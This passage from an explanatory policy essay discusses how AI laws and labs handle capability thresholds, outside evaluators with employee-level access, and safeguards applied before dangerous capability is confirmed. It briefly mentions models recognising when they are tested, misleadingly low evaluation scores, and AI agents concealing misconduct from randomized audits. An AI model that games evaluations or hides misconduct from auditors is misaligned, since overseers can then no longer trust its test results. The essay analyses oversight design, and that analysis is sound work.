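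The EU AI Act combines signals more loosely. The European Commission can impose the extra duties on a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model to be similarly capable, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose the risks those duties address. The Commission's power makes it less useful for a developer to stay just under the threshold, although the Commission first has to notice the model.

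A law could also increase duties gradually with compute or capability. This would weaken the incentive to stop just short of a threshold, for the same reason that a flatter lending rule discourages manipulation. It would be much harder to reduce permissions as losses rise, as happens with European payment firms, because the worst outcomes here are too rare and too severe to wait for.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

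Outsiders can run the tests instead of the developer, but a brief outside test may find less than the developer's own. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 blog post, inferred that the UK government's evaluators had received only shallow access to that model. It argued that such evaluators could miss dangerous abilities that users would find later with more time and better methods. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

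Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of the company's research done by AI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four organisations, including METR. It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

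Inside access helps most with manipulation that leaves records. An evaluator who can see how much effort went into a test, or which models supplied the training data, can notice a misleadingly low score, much as a Spanish auditor can compare a manufacturer's sales with its customers' purchases. Access helps less when the model recognises the test, because even the developer may not know that it has. Evaluators also still depend on the company for access, and OpenAI's evaluators work only within an agreed scope.

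In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) find that even rare audits can deter misconduct by AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agents cannot predict the audits, and the penalties can be large enough.

### Safeguards before the threshold is confirmed

Developers can also apply stronger safeguards when the result is uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI took the same approach to biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent that July.

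If safeguards apply only after a test shows that a model is dangerous, a developer can delay them by testing carelessly. Careless testing should not have this effect if safeguards apply until tests show that the model is safe enough. The developer may still accept a low score too easily, so the tests have to be demanding enough for a low score to be good evidence that the model is safe.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk, and that the benchmarks that could establish this limit are running out. A model that gets nearly everything right on the hardest available test may be just above the test's level or far beyond it. If no test can show that a new model is below the threshold, the cautious policy is to give every new frontier model the safeguards as a minimum, regardless of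 its test results.

Whether a company will apply a safeguard early depends on how much it costs. Anthropic's cascade of misuse filters adds only about 1% to computing costs, so applying it early has little downside beyond some extra refusals. Strong protection against theft is far more expensive, and delaying a release can lose customers to a competitor. Developers will therefore still have a reason to prefer low scores on the tests that trigger those safeguards.
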